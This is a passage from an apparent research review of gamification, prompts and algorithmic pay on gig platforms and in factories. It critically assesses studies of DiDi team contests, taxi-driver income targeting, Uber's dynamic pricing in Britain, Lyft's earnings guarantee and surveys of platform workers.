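| Jacket lines without | 57.5% | 62.1% | +4.5 |

Efficiency rose by 8.1 points on the trouser lines and fell by 9.4 points on the jacket line, compared with the other lines making the same product. The scanners' average effect across all the lines was too small to distinguish from zero, so a manager who looked only at the average would have missed both changes.

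The interviews suggest why the results differed between the two products. Trouser workers had simple, repetitive tasks, and many set themselves a goal of 100 percent efficiency, although the factory's engineers expected only 80. One said that once her efficiency dropped, "I've lost—game over." Jacket workers cared about whether a seam wrinkled, which the count did not measure. One found the game hard to resist but not fun, and another called the scanner a "watchman machine".

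Unlike Burawoy's machinists, the trouser workers earned no bonus for winning, but many still played, alone and against their own earlier scores. This is some of the best evidence that a score can make people work harder even when no money depends on it. It does not fully separate the effect of play from that of surveillance, since workers may feel watched even when they know that nobody checks the figures.

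Managers chose the lines nearest the engineers' offices for the scanners, rather than choosing at random, and only one jacket line had them. That line had been 11 points ahead of the others, so it might have drifted back toward the average anyway, but Ranganathan and Benson tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. Comparing tasks within the trouser lines provides a useful check. Efficiency there fell by about 4 points on the most complex tasks, such as attaching waistbands, and rose by about 5 points on simpler ones, such as attaching labels, though the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

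### Feedback on driving

Feedback can also improve the quality of work without making it longer or faster. *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, by Athey, Castillo and Chandar, includes a randomised experiment with Uber drivers in Chicago, which Savchuk (2025) describes in *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*. Uber already sent drivers weekly reports comparing their driving with other people's, and the researchers gave some drivers a more detailed dashboard covering individual trips. These drivers improved more than the control group, and the worst tenth improved most. Savchuk does not report how much they improved.

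The researchers also examined about 6.9 million rides from early 2017 to see what drivers did after Uber warned them about low ratings. Drivers handled their phones less, kept a steadier speed and took more efficient routes, according to data from their phones. This part was not randomised. Uber sent warnings to drivers who had just had a run of poor ratings, and some of them would have done better afterwards anyway. The warnings also carried a threat of deactivation, but drivers kept up the improvement after Uber told them they were no longer at risk, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

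Athey thinks many drivers do not realise that they brake hard more often than others. If so, they learned something true about their own work from the dashboard, which is what Calo and Rosenblat ask of good design. Passengers and drivers both got safer rides, and drivers did not have to work extra hours for them. The savings that the Tauber team projected for Amazon, by contrast, depended on people handling more goods.

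### Games that employees did not choose

In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard (2013) tested whether employees enjoy a game that management has imposed on them, using a field experiment at a start-up that sold discounted deals from local businesses. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they emailed 448 salespeople about the 18-day experiment, while strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* puts the number studied at 242. Mollick and Rothbard also measured consent, or how far each person embraced the game.

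Salespeople who embraced the game felt better at work, and those who did not felt worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *People Love Games but Does Gamification Work* reports that performance fell slightly among people who had not accepted the game and did not improve among the rest.

The experimenters could assign people to play the game but could not assign their attitude to it. Someone who welcomes a sales contest may already like selling or like her manager, so the result does not prove that persuading a reluctant colleague to accept the contest would make that colleague happier. A laboratory follow-up found that people's consent depended partly on whether the game seemed legitimate and whether they felt they had some control. *Are we having fun at work yet*, in strategy+business, describes similar findings from interviews at two European telemarketing firms. Many employees were annoyed or anxious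 about compulsory contests, especially when the prizes were small and the game seemed peripheral to their job.

Given these results, Amazon had good reason to make its warehouse games optional. But an optional game attracts people who enjoy it, so its players' speed and good mood are weak evidence of how it would affect other workers.

### Team contests at DiDi

The largest public trials come from DiDi, China's dominant ride-hail company. Ai, Chen and colleagues ran the first in the southern city of Dongguan in August 2017 and describe it in *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy*. DiDi texted 24,000 fairly active drivers an invitation to a team contest, and 2,343 signed up. The researchers used a lottery to put 1,750 volunteers into teams of seven and 350 into a control group that drove as usual. The results therefore apply to the roughly 10% of invited drivers who volunteered.

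Each team faced another of similar strength. The busiest driver in one team competed with the busiest in the other, the second busiest with the second busiest, and so on. Whoever completed more trips that day won the match, and a team won if it took at least four of the seven matches. There were five contest days, each followed by a day off, and prizes averaged 15 yuan (about $2.25) per driver per contest day.

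Drivers in teams worked 46 minutes a day longer than the control group and took in 35 yuan (12 percent) more in fares. Both groups had signed up at a busy point in their driving. Compared with two weeks earlier, daily takings fell by 24 yuan in the control group and rose by 11 yuan among drivers in teams, so most of the effect came from drivers who would otherwise have cut back.

They earned the extra money mainly by driving longer rather than faster. DiDi's drivers kept 81 percent of fares, so they made about 37 yuan ($5.50) per extra hour, before fuel and prizes. DiDi's share of the extra fares was less than 7 yuan per driver per day, under half the cost of the prizes, so on commission alone the contest lost money while it ran. The company may have thought the loss worthwhile for quicker pickups and more loyal drivers. There were signs that contest drivers kept working longer for two weeks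 afterwards, but by four weeks the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

The effect was larger, at 1.2 hours and 19 percent, in teams whose captain had contacted the members and returned a short questionnaire about them. Other teams showed no clear change. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to communication, which strengthens people's attachment to a team. That may be right, but communication was not randomly assigned. A team of seven keen drivers would be more likely both to answer the captain's calls and to work late.

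The prizes provide a better test of whether team spirit matters. Some drivers got 30 yuan for winning their own match, others got 30 yuan each if their team won, and a third group had half of each. With a team prize, a driver's own match decides the outcome only if her six teammates split three wins to three, which happens 5 times in 16 in an even contest. A driver who cared only about money would therefore have less than a third as much reason to win her match as with an individual prize.

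In teams of people from the same part of China, the team prize nevertheless produced the most work. Those drivers took in 42 yuan a day more than similar drivers with individual prizes, and 68 yuan more than those with the mixed prize. Loyalty to people from home is a plausible explanation, although it doesn't explain why the mixed prize came last when it should have fallen between the other two. The researchers found no such pattern in the other four kinds of team, and the 42-yuan difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

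Of the drivers who answered a survey afterwards, 88 percent liked the contest and 70 percent said they had made friends. But only a quarter of participants replied, and those who had enjoyed the contest or won money were presumably more willing to do so.

### Rankings without prizes

A second trial, reported in *Virtual Teams for the Modern Workforce* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2020), tested rankings without cash prizes on 27,790 drivers in Beijing, Taiyuan and Kunming in late 2018. The drivers had first spent a week competing in teams for cash. For the next three weeks, one group could see their team's rank against four others and their own rank within the team. A second group saw only their rank within the team, and the control group saw only their own statistics. Everyone got a daily reminder to look at the app, so the trial could separate the effect of the rankings from that of the reminder.

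Drivers who could see a ranking took in 1.7 percent more than the control group, or about 35 yuan a week. The earlier contest had added about that much in a day. The two trials differed in city and length, but the gap suggests that the prizes caused much of the increase in Dongguan. A small effect can still matter to an operator, since a leaderboard costs almost nothing to run. *Virtual teams in a gig economy* (2022), the published version, confirms that ranked drivers also worked longer hours. Those who had seen the team rankings were still working longer hours three months after the experiment ended.

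Rankings did not work everywhere. They had no detectable effect in Kunming, where 98 percent of passengers' requests were already matched with a driver, compared with 90 percent in the other two cities. In Taiyuan, drivers who had seen only their individual ranks took in 6 percent less than the control group during a week-long cash contest that DiDi held immediately afterwards. Ranking drivers against their own teammates may weaken the team, but this result comes from one city and could be chance.

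### Predicting who will respond

DiDi expanded the contests without waiting for the second trial. In 2018 it held 1,548 of them in 180 cities, usually leaving out a random tenth of the drivers who had signed up but not found a team. In *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects of Large-scale Team Competitions in a Ride-sharing Economy*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2020) used 520 of these contests, with 520,611 drivers, to predict how much each driver would respond. On average, a contest raised a driver's daily revenue by 22 percent.

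They first calculated how each driver's daily revenue changed between an ordinary period and the contest, and subtracted the average change among the drivers kept back. If a driver's revenue rose from 300 yuan to 360 while the average for those kept back fell from 300 to 290, her individual effect was 70 yuan. They then trained models to predict that figure from 555 facts about the driver, her team, the contest and the city, and tested them on later contests. The best model's typical error was 148 yuan a day, 24.5 percent smaller than the error from predicting the same effect for everyone.

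An error of 148 yuan is large, about half of what the Dongguan drivers took in on an ordinary day. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with contests. A driver whose car was in the garage during the ordinary period would earn more during the contest period even without a contest, but the calculation counts the increase as a response to it. One of the strongest predictors was how far a driver's earlier revenue fell below her team's average. Ye and colleagues attribute this to teammates raising her performance, but her earlier revenue may have been low only because she had a bad fortnight.

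Even an imperfect prediction can be valuable. In an invented example, an operator offers 1,000 drivers a $6 bonus for working on Friday evening. Of these, 600 would have worked anyway, 100 work only because of the bonus, and 300 stay at home. The operator pays $4,200 in bonuses. If each additional driver brings in $30 of commission, it earns an extra $3,000 and loses $1,200 overall. Next time, it uses a model to choose 200 drivers to receive the offer. Of these, 80 work only because of the bonus, 40 would have worked anyway, and 80 stay at home. The operator pays $720 in bonuses and earns an extra $2,400, so it gains $1,680 overall.

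The operator first offered the bonus to every driver, but now offers it to drivers whose behaviour it is likely to change. Of the 600 drivers who reliably work on Fridays, 560 no longer get it, because the operator expects them to work without it. Drivers cannot tell from their screens why they did or did not receive an offer.

DiDi's contests had their largest effects on drivers in their forties and on those who rented their cars from a DiDi partner, which makes this more troubling. Ye and colleagues suggest that middle-aged drivers may be under more financial pressure and that renters may need to cover the rental. A model can identify people who need the bonus money without any data on their debts. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulative to secretly match a target to a driver's unpaid bills, and a model trained only to predict revenue could come close to doing that without anyone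 intending it.

Ye and colleagues used the model to redesign whole contests, and did not report individual offers of this kind. They simulated what would have happened in three real contests if DiDi had changed the rules. The largest simulated gain in the average effect was 26 percent, in a contest that had used the worst available design. Another contest already had the best design and gained nothing. The estimates also rest on correlations, and Ye and colleagues caution that removing a prize might discourage drivers from signing up.

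The three recommended changes were to stop rewarding the last-placed team, stop giving the winning captain an extra bonus, and count every member's results. DiDi had often left out a team's lowest score, which, according to the leaderboard study, let one driver take a day off without hurting the others. In the model, leaving out that score was associated with lower revenue. An operator that followed the advice would get more trips partly because a driver's day off would hurt her teammates, and the model's measure of success would not include the lost rest.

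### What the trials left out

Ai and colleagues reported drivers' daily hours, trips and revenue, but not whether contests changed hourly earnings, which they could have calculated from DiDi's records of each driver's hours and revenue. The second trial's registration, *Inter-team status competition for ride sharing* (Chen and Mei, 2018), names productivity and driver retention as the outcomes of interest. Registering a trial in advance makes a disappointing result harder to hide, but it doesn't ensure that researchers measure hourly earnings.

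Retention is especially hard to interpret. A driver may stay because she has made friends in her team, or because she now depends on bonuses from the contests. Asking her a month later whether she was glad to have worked the extra hours would help distinguish the two. Mollick and Rothbard did measure how people felt, and found harm that would have looked minor from sales figures alone.

Fatigue should be easier to study than regret. Uber's phone data from Chicago already included sudden braking and phone use. Uber could compare how people drive in the last hours of a quest with how they drive at the same time on other nights, or offer the quest to a random half of them.

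The trials also provide little evidence about what happens when everyone takes part. In Dongguan, 1,750 drivers competed in a city with 480,000 registered ones, so their extra trips hardly affected anybody else. If most drivers join a contest, they compete for the same passengers. This fits the absence of an effect in Kunming, where passengers rarely lacked a car, and the finding by Ye and colleagues that contests worked best in cities short of drivers. A trial that randomised whole cities could measure the loss to drivers outside the contest as well as the gain to those in it.

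Operators also decide which results outsiders see. DiDi helped fund the analysis of its contests, and some of the researchers worked for the company. The published papers include failures, such as Kunming, but outsiders don't know which other tests DiDi ran. When Supply Chain Dive reported on Amazon's warehouse games, Amazon had not released the performance gains from them. A journalist revealed Lyft's 2013 test of describing a quiet shift as a loss. No operator appears to have published a randomised trial of the message that urges drivers not to log off, although such a trial would be among the simplest to run.

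## Pay and trip records: what large datasets and worker-led audits show

A driver who goes home once she has made $300 works ten hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and twelve on a day that pays $25. Standard economic theory predicts the reverse, because someone who can choose her hours should work more when an hour pays more. By stopping at a fixed sum, which economists call income targeting, she earns $600 for 22 hours of work. She would have earned $610 by working twelve hours on the higher-paying day and ten on the other.

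Showing drivers how close they are to some total works only if totals affect when they stop driving. Economists have argued for nearly thirty years about whether they do, mostly using records from New York taxis. Taxi drivers there typically leased a cab for a twelve-hour shift, kept all the fares and could stop whenever they liked.

### The dispute over income targeting

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues compared drivers' hours with their hourly earnings in three sets of records. In two of the three, drivers worked significantly less on days when hourly earnings were higher. Inexperienced drivers worked roughly 10 percent fewer hours on days when hourly earnings were 10 percent higher, as would happen if they all stopped after earning a fixed sum.

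The samples were small, ranging from 70 shifts to 1,044, and the drivers had filled in the records by hand. Since hourly earnings are the day's takings divided by the hours worked, a mistake in the hours also distorts the hourly earnings. If a driver takes in $250 in ten hours but the sheet shows eight, he appears to have worked a shorter day at $31.25 an hour instead of a longer one at $25. Enough mistakes like this would look like income targeting. Camerer and colleagues used other drivers' earnings on the same day to correct for this, but they had few other drivers to use.

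*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) draws on electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year. Farber analysed more than five million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers and, like Camerer and colleagues, measured how good each day was by other drivers' earnings. When hourly earnings rose 10 percent, drivers worked about 6 percent more hours. The response was stronger on night shifts, when drivers could more easily stay out because they did not have to hand the cab over at a busy time.

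Farber also tested a popular illustration of the theory, that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early and go home. About 7 percent fewer taxis were on the road in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather, because the extra passengers only made up for slower traffic. Drivers therefore could not have reached a target sooner. Farber thinks some of them disliked driving in the rain.

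His records also limit how much income targeting could explain. In the most developed version of the theory, a driver bases her target on what she expects to earn, so only unexpectedly high or low earnings can make her stop early or late. About seven-eighths of the variation in hourly earnings was predictable, mostly from the hour and the day of the week. New drivers who responded least to higher pay were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to work longer on good days.

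Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found a form of targeting that does not show up in daily averages. They used the 2013 records to estimate how a driver's chance of stopping after a trip depended on how much he had earned and when. After eight and a half hours of work, a driver who had earned 10 percent more that day was 3 percent more likely to stop, which would raise a chance of 20 in 100, for example, to 20.6. If all the extra money had come in the last hour, he was 10 percent more likely to stop, which would raise the same chance to 22 in 100. Extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference.

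They explain this with an earnings target that changes during the shift. A driver who has a good morning soon expects to earn more that day, and they estimate that the target adjusts for about 40 percent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90 percent within four. This would explain why Farber found that drivers generally work longer on good days, even though some go home after a windfall late in a shift. But a very good hour may also be tiring, which would produce a similar pattern without any target.

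Ride-hail drivers show some of the same behaviour. In *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023) studied 358 days of records from a New York platform, which Lomboy (2019) identifies as Via. The platform guaranteed most of its drivers an hourly rate, and the records included its offers to drivers even when they did not work. Higher offers made drivers more likely to work, and to work longer, at most times of day. Drivers were less likely to carry on if they had earned more than others who had worked equally long that day, and more likely to carry on if they had worked longer than others who had earned the same amount.

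Allon and colleagues call this last pattern inertia. They suggest several causes, including habit and a form of work addiction that frequent, unpredictable rewards encourage. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who has set aside the whole day for driving will drive in both the morning and the evening. They accounted for each driver's usual habits, but pay records don't show what a driver had planned for a given day.

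A daily income target isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom used the cash they needed that day as their target. Dupas and Robinson suspect the target helped drivers keep going at a job so physically hard that they would otherwise have been tempted to stop early.

### What this implies for earnings goals

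People tend to feel a shortfall from a goal more strongly than an equal gain beyond it. Sinchaisri, in *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Workers*, gives this as one reason workers may respond to their progress and not just to the current rate of pay. The taxi records suggest that the effect is real but modest, depends mainly on the last few hours, and weakens with experience. An app's designers could still use it by setting the goal themselves, as Uber did with the message that appeared when drivers tried to log off.

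Such a message may help the driver, depending on when she sees it. Thakral and Tô found that a good hour predicts better-than-usual earnings in the next one, so a driver who goes home after a windfall often leaves at the wrong time. If the app truthfully told her that the next hour was likely to pay well, and she stayed, both she and the operator would gain.

A message telling a driver that she is $10 short of a round number encourages her to stay out when her time earns the least, because she is more likely to be short on a slow night. Lyft's assistant, which plans a shift around a daily earnings target, could have the same effect if it plans longer shifts on bad days and shorter ones on good days. Experienced taxi drivers mostly learned to work longer on good days and stop earlier on bad ones. But none of these records measures the effect of a prompt, because taxi meters don't display earnings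 goals, and Allon and colleagues did not compare drivers who saw a prompt with drivers who did not.

### British drivers' own records

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to get its pay records, but Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got theirs from drivers for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their personal data from Uber under British data protection law. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers worked out what the files meant with help from drivers and organisers, and matched payments to trips by timestamp because Uber had not given the trips identifying numbers. The resulting dataset covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers also joined a session to help decide what to measure.

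The drivers particularly wanted to know what had changed since Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Before that, fares depended on a trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In February 2023 Uber began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip in London, and by that summer throughout the country. Both amounts depend on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see what they will earn but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask.

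| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, trips and driving to pickups only | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour of trips and pickups | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but leave out fuel, insurance and other costs. The "before" figures for Uber's share and income come from an earlier period ending in February 2022, because the files Uber supplied for the following year no longer included what passengers had paid.

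Hourly pay fell by 14 percent if waiting counts as work and by 3 percent if it doesn't. British courts have held that waiting counts, but Uber pays drivers only once they accept a trip. The gap between the two figures implies that drivers spent about 60 percent of their time on the app collecting or carrying passengers before the change and about 53 percent after. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Drivers at the session blamed an influx of recruits.

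Time on the app can overstate how long people work. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, a study of American Uber drivers, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) note that a driver may leave the app on while doing another job or make no effort to wait somewhere busy. This could explain the fall only if the British drivers started doing it more often in 2023.

The averages also hide differences between drivers. Of the 114 drivers for whom Binns and colleagues had continuous records over the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand. The 21 whose pay rose accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, but neither their hours nor their experience explained the difference.

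### How Uber's share stayed the same and rose

The study found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Responding to earlier press reports of a share as high as 47 percent, an Uber spokesperson said such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The study's mean share of 25 percent supports the claim of stability.

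That mean gives a £5 trip the same weight as a £50 one, but Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares. If it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 percent, but it has taken £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34 percent. Under the old system it would have taken £12.50. Uber's income for each hour that drivers spent on trips and pickups could therefore rise by 38 percent without any change in its average share. If the two income figures are not adjusted for inflation, inflation accounts for part of that rise.

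Around the end of 2024, Uber started showing drivers its average share for each week. Uber's figure is lower than the one Binns and colleagues calculated because it deducts passengers' discounts and charges that Uber passes on to others. The researchers count the undiscounted fare because the discount was Uber's decision. Both methods are defensible, but drivers cannot check either one against a particular trip because Uber does not show them its share of each fare.

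Under the old commission, the driver and Uber also both gained from a higher fare. If a passenger paid £10 more, the driver got £7.50 of it. Now she may get none of it. She can still decide whether the pay on the screen is worth the journey, and one driver who complained to Uber said the company told him he had seen the price and accepted it. But she can no longer easily tell whether a low offer reflects a low fare or a large cut for Uber.

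### Whether pay became unpredictable

Drivers said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, with more than 60 facts about each, such as its length and the time of day, and used them to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 when predicting pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023.

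Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful, at least for a while. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could presumably learn the new pattern. Other results make that conclusion about dynamic pricing less certain. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, these older models should have failed too. The very poor score for 2023 may be partly due to the changes Uber made to its records in 2022, or to the models' sensitivity to outliers.

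The models also used each trip's distance and duration. Before a shift, a driver tries to predict whether she will get any trips at all, and the rise in waiting time is better evidence that this became harder.

The study covered only 258 of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. Their ages and sex were fairly close to those of other drivers, but people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with the company. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group without dynamic pricing, so the new system, the extra drivers and changes in passenger demand could all have contributed to lower pay and longer waits. The evidence on Uber's share is firmer, because the new system is designed to vary that share from trip to trip.

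### Pay that varies by trip and pay that varies by worker

Suppose a trip to the airport pays £18 at three o'clock and £22 at five. Drivers may find the difference confusing, but they are all offered the same prices. If the app instead offers one driver £19 for the five o'clock trip because her record suggests she will accept it, and would offer a choosier colleague £22, her pay is personalised.

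The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for companies' use of software to pay people different amounts for similar work. In a passage that Binns and colleagues quote, she describes an "algorithmic gamblification" of work, in which companies use data collected on the job to change the basic terms of pay and so undermine workers' chances of a stable income. Personalised pay makes income unfair as well as uncertain, and workers can't see the unfairness because each sees only her own offer. It could also penalise people for needing the work, if the software offers less to those who rarely refuse.

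The British records show that pay and Uber's share vary by trip, but not that Uber offers different drivers different pay for the same trip. Some drivers' earnings fell further than others', but the drivers worked in different places at different times, and the files don't show what Uber would have offered another driver for the same trip. The drivers who did better also tended to accept more requests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Uber mainly used personalised pay to give compliant drivers less.

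However, Uber's chief executive has described something close to personalisation. He told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, and that it was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Some of this could benefit drivers, since one who likes long journeys would be glad to get more of them at the ordinary price. But his mention of price means that Uber was interested in more than matching drivers with trips they like.

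Allon and colleagues provide direct evidence of personalised pay at Via. They report that in 2016 and 2017 the company set a base rate and a bonus rate for each driver. An algorithm chose the final rate based on the driver's recent work history and type of vehicle, and every evening Via texted drivers their rates for the next day. About a third of shifts carried a bonus, which averaged half the base rate.

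Drivers whom Via offered $65 an hour were less likely to work than those it offered $45. Via set offers partly by how inactive a driver had been, so the highest offers probably went to drivers who were already unlikely to work. A driver who worked every week may therefore have earned less for the same hour than one who seldom worked. An operator could use DiDi's prediction models to save money in much the same way.

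Allon and colleagues simulated offers that accounted for income targeting and inertia, and estimated that the platform could get 22 percent more driving for the same money, or the same amount of driving for 30 percent less money. These are simulated results, and drivers might leave for a competitor if their offers got worse. In Lomboy's account, Allon said the results had implications for personalising pay, and that he also planned to test ways of persuading drivers not to work.

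### What flexible hours are worth

Low or uncertain pay may still be a fair exchange for the freedom to choose when to work. Chen and colleagues estimated the value of that freedom from the hourly records of nearly 200,000 drivers for UberX, Uber's standard American service, between September 2015 and April 2016. They start from a driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay for which she would work in a given hour. If she drives one day when she can expect $15 an hour but stays home on another when she could expect $25, her time must have been worth more to her on the second day.

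Suppose driving pays $20 an hour. On Tuesday evening a driver would work for as little as $10, so she gains $10 for each hour she drives. On Wednesday her child is ill and she wouldn't work for less than $30. If she drives for Uber, she can work on Tuesday and stay at home on Wednesday. A job that paid the same wage but required both evenings would leave her no better off, because she would lose on Wednesday the $10 an hour she gained on Tuesday.

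Chen and colleagues found that drivers' reservation wages, the lowest pay they would work for, varied so much that flexible hours gave them more than twice the benefit of less flexible arrangements. With fixed hours at the same pay, drivers would work less than a third as many hours. This is strong evidence that many drivers use the freedom Uber advertises and would lose something important without it. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the four researchers, and another was a former employee with stock options. Their agreement allowed Uber to check how the paper presented confidential information but not to influence its findings.

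The estimate covers drivers who had already chosen Uber, and who probably value flexibility more than most workers do. It also compares flexible and fixed hours at the same pay, though a job with fixed hours might pay more or include benefits. Chen and colleagues note that letting anyone log on at any time lowers pay to whatever the least demanding driver will accept.

This method has a further problem when an app steers its drivers, because researchers infer what an hour is worth to a driver from whether she works it. If a message persuades her to drive another hour for $15, they assume she valued that hour at less than $15 and count the difference as a benefit to her, even if she regrets it the next morning. The records can show that drivers' hours are flexible, but not how freely drivers chose them.

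A platform can offer flexible hours without hiding how pay works. Uber's drivers could choose their hours just as freely when they earned a fixed share of every fare.

### Lyft's guarantee and what drivers did with it

On 6 February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in some large markets at least 70 percent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. If passengers paid $1,000 after those charges and the driver had received $660, Lyft would add $40. Lyft also began showing drivers what the passenger paid for each trip and how much Lyft kept. Other markets got both changes three months later.

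Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used this delay as a natural experiment. Lyft gave them records of more than 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which got the changes early, and two neighbouring markets, which did not. They followed 75,482 drivers for 25 weeks. Once the new terms applied to a driver, they compared the change in her work with the change among similar drivers still on the old terms.

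Drivers on the new terms worked an estimated 8.6 to 33.3 percent more hours a week, depending on the comparison. Lyft's income per hour from these drivers also rose, so the company did not pay for the guarantee out of its own earnings. Riders opened the app about 3 percent more often in Los Angeles than in the neighbouring markets, and in the busiest areas they waited about 3 percent less.

The lowest estimate, 8.6 percent, is probably the most reliable. Drivers moved to the new terms when they completed a trip that ended in Los Angeles, which those who were ill or on holiday that week could not do. Being on the new terms was therefore partly a sign of being at work. Li and colleagues tried several ways around this, such as comparing drivers who had worked just inside the city's boundary with others who had worked just outside it. The 8.6 percent comes from comparing 1,335 Los Angeles drivers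 with themselves a year earlier. Even these drivers had to be at work in the first week of the policy to be included, so the true effect could be smaller.

The reported rise in hourly earnings, at least 18 percent, is harder to interpret. The averages appear to count weeks without any driving as zero hourly earnings, so a driver who goes from no work to ordinary work looks as if her hourly pay has jumped. Lyft's records also covered only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. If the extra driving made everyone wait longer between requests, the study would have missed it, and the British drivers lost most of their pay to waiting.

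Li and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the new information. Hours rose by 31 percent among drivers who had already received more than 70 percent of passengers' payments in every earlier week, even though the guarantee offered them little beyond reassurance. Hours rose by 42 percent among drivers who had sometimes received less. This may mean the information mattered more than the money. But both figures come from the comparison that gave the largest overall effect, and any error in it would inflate both alike. The 11-point difference between them is more reliable, and it suggests that the guarantee had some effect of its own.

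Drivers seem to have used what they learned. They did a larger share of their trips at peak times and in busy areas, and they cancelled slightly more often. Some of the extra hours may have replaced work on Uber rather than free time, since early results suggest that drivers who worked for more than one platform responded most. Drivers who only moved hours from one app to another because the terms were clearer would not be working more or getting more tired.

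A guaranteed share of fares doesn't set a minimum hourly wage, so the evidence doesn't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that guarantees like this could replace minimum pay laws. A driver whose passengers pay $200 during ten hours on the app is sure of $14 an hour, but if passengers pay only $120 for the same hours in a quiet week, the guarantee falls to $8.40 an hour. The Lyft study is better evidence against secrecy, because drivers drove more for Lyft when it showed them exactly how much it took from each fare.

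## Surveys and injury records: how common the harms are

Pay records show what a driver earned and when she stopped, but not whether she feared losing her account or got hurt at work. Researchers learn about fear by asking workers, and about warehouse injuries mainly from records that American employers send to the government. Because these workers also face quotas, low pay and physical strain, neither kind of evidence isolates what games, prompts or ratings contribute.

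### Drivers and couriers in Texas

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 people in Texas who carried passengers or delivered food and groceries for apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. They answered between December 2022 and March 2023. About half (65) were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and platforms had already deactivated 40 of them at least once. Most of those 40 said they got no explanation or an inadequate one. More than a third of all respondents had been in a car accident at work, and about a quarter had suffered a work-related injury.

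Fewer than 20 people, nearly half of the deactivated workers, said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. A platform may also be following its normal procedure when it suspends a driver during an investigation and then clears her, although she loses the income either way.

Median pay was $5.12 an hour, nearly 30 percent below the federal minimum wage. Drivers received more than this, because Human Rights Watch subtracted fuel and other expenses, as well as the value of benefits that employees get on top of wages.

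Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection of these workers, says the sample is not representative. It wrote the questions with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, which hired a platform worker in each of three cities to find respondents online and at places such as restaurants and airports. Each verified respondent received a $15 gift card. Of the 476 people who answered at least one question, 127 remained after Human Rights Watch removed fraudulent, ineligible and extreme responses. People with a grievance were probably more willing to take part, so the true share of Texan drivers who fear deactivation could be well below half.

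Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025), a press release, goes further and says apps are "designed to keep gig workers on the job for long hours and low pay". Alejandro G., a Houston driver whom the organisation interviewed, sometimes stayed out until four or five in the morning to make another $50 or $60. But he had fallen behind on his rent and car payments, which would have been reason enough to keep driving even if the app had not been designed to encourage it.

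The complaint that pay is impossible to understand is better supported, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on who answered a survey. In October 2022 Human Rights Watch asked Uber and Lyft which factors their software uses to calculate pay, and both declined to say.

### Online workers in Europe

Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026) reports on a much larger survey, of 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who do all their platform work online, such as programmers, teachers and translators. Eurofound ran the survey with the European Labour Authority, using a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) and aiming for 300 to 500 respondents in each country. The sample allows comparisons between groups of respondents, but the percentages may not hold for online workers in general, let alone for drivers.

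According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), platforms tracked the working time of 78 percent of respondents and monitored the screens of 53 percent. About two-thirds worked with leaderboards and nearly three-quarters with points or ratings. Between 20 and 27 percent, depending on the group, used platforms that immediately suspend or dismiss people for substandard work.

Eurofound also sorted respondents by the combination of controls they faced. Forty-three percent worked under "comprehensive control", with close surveillance, game elements, penalties and little say over which tasks they got. Another 29 percent had strong game elements and little choice of task, but less surveillance. The remaining 28 percent largely chose their own tasks. These categories come closer than the Texas survey to measuring choice, though they cover choice of task and not whether people felt free to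 stop working.

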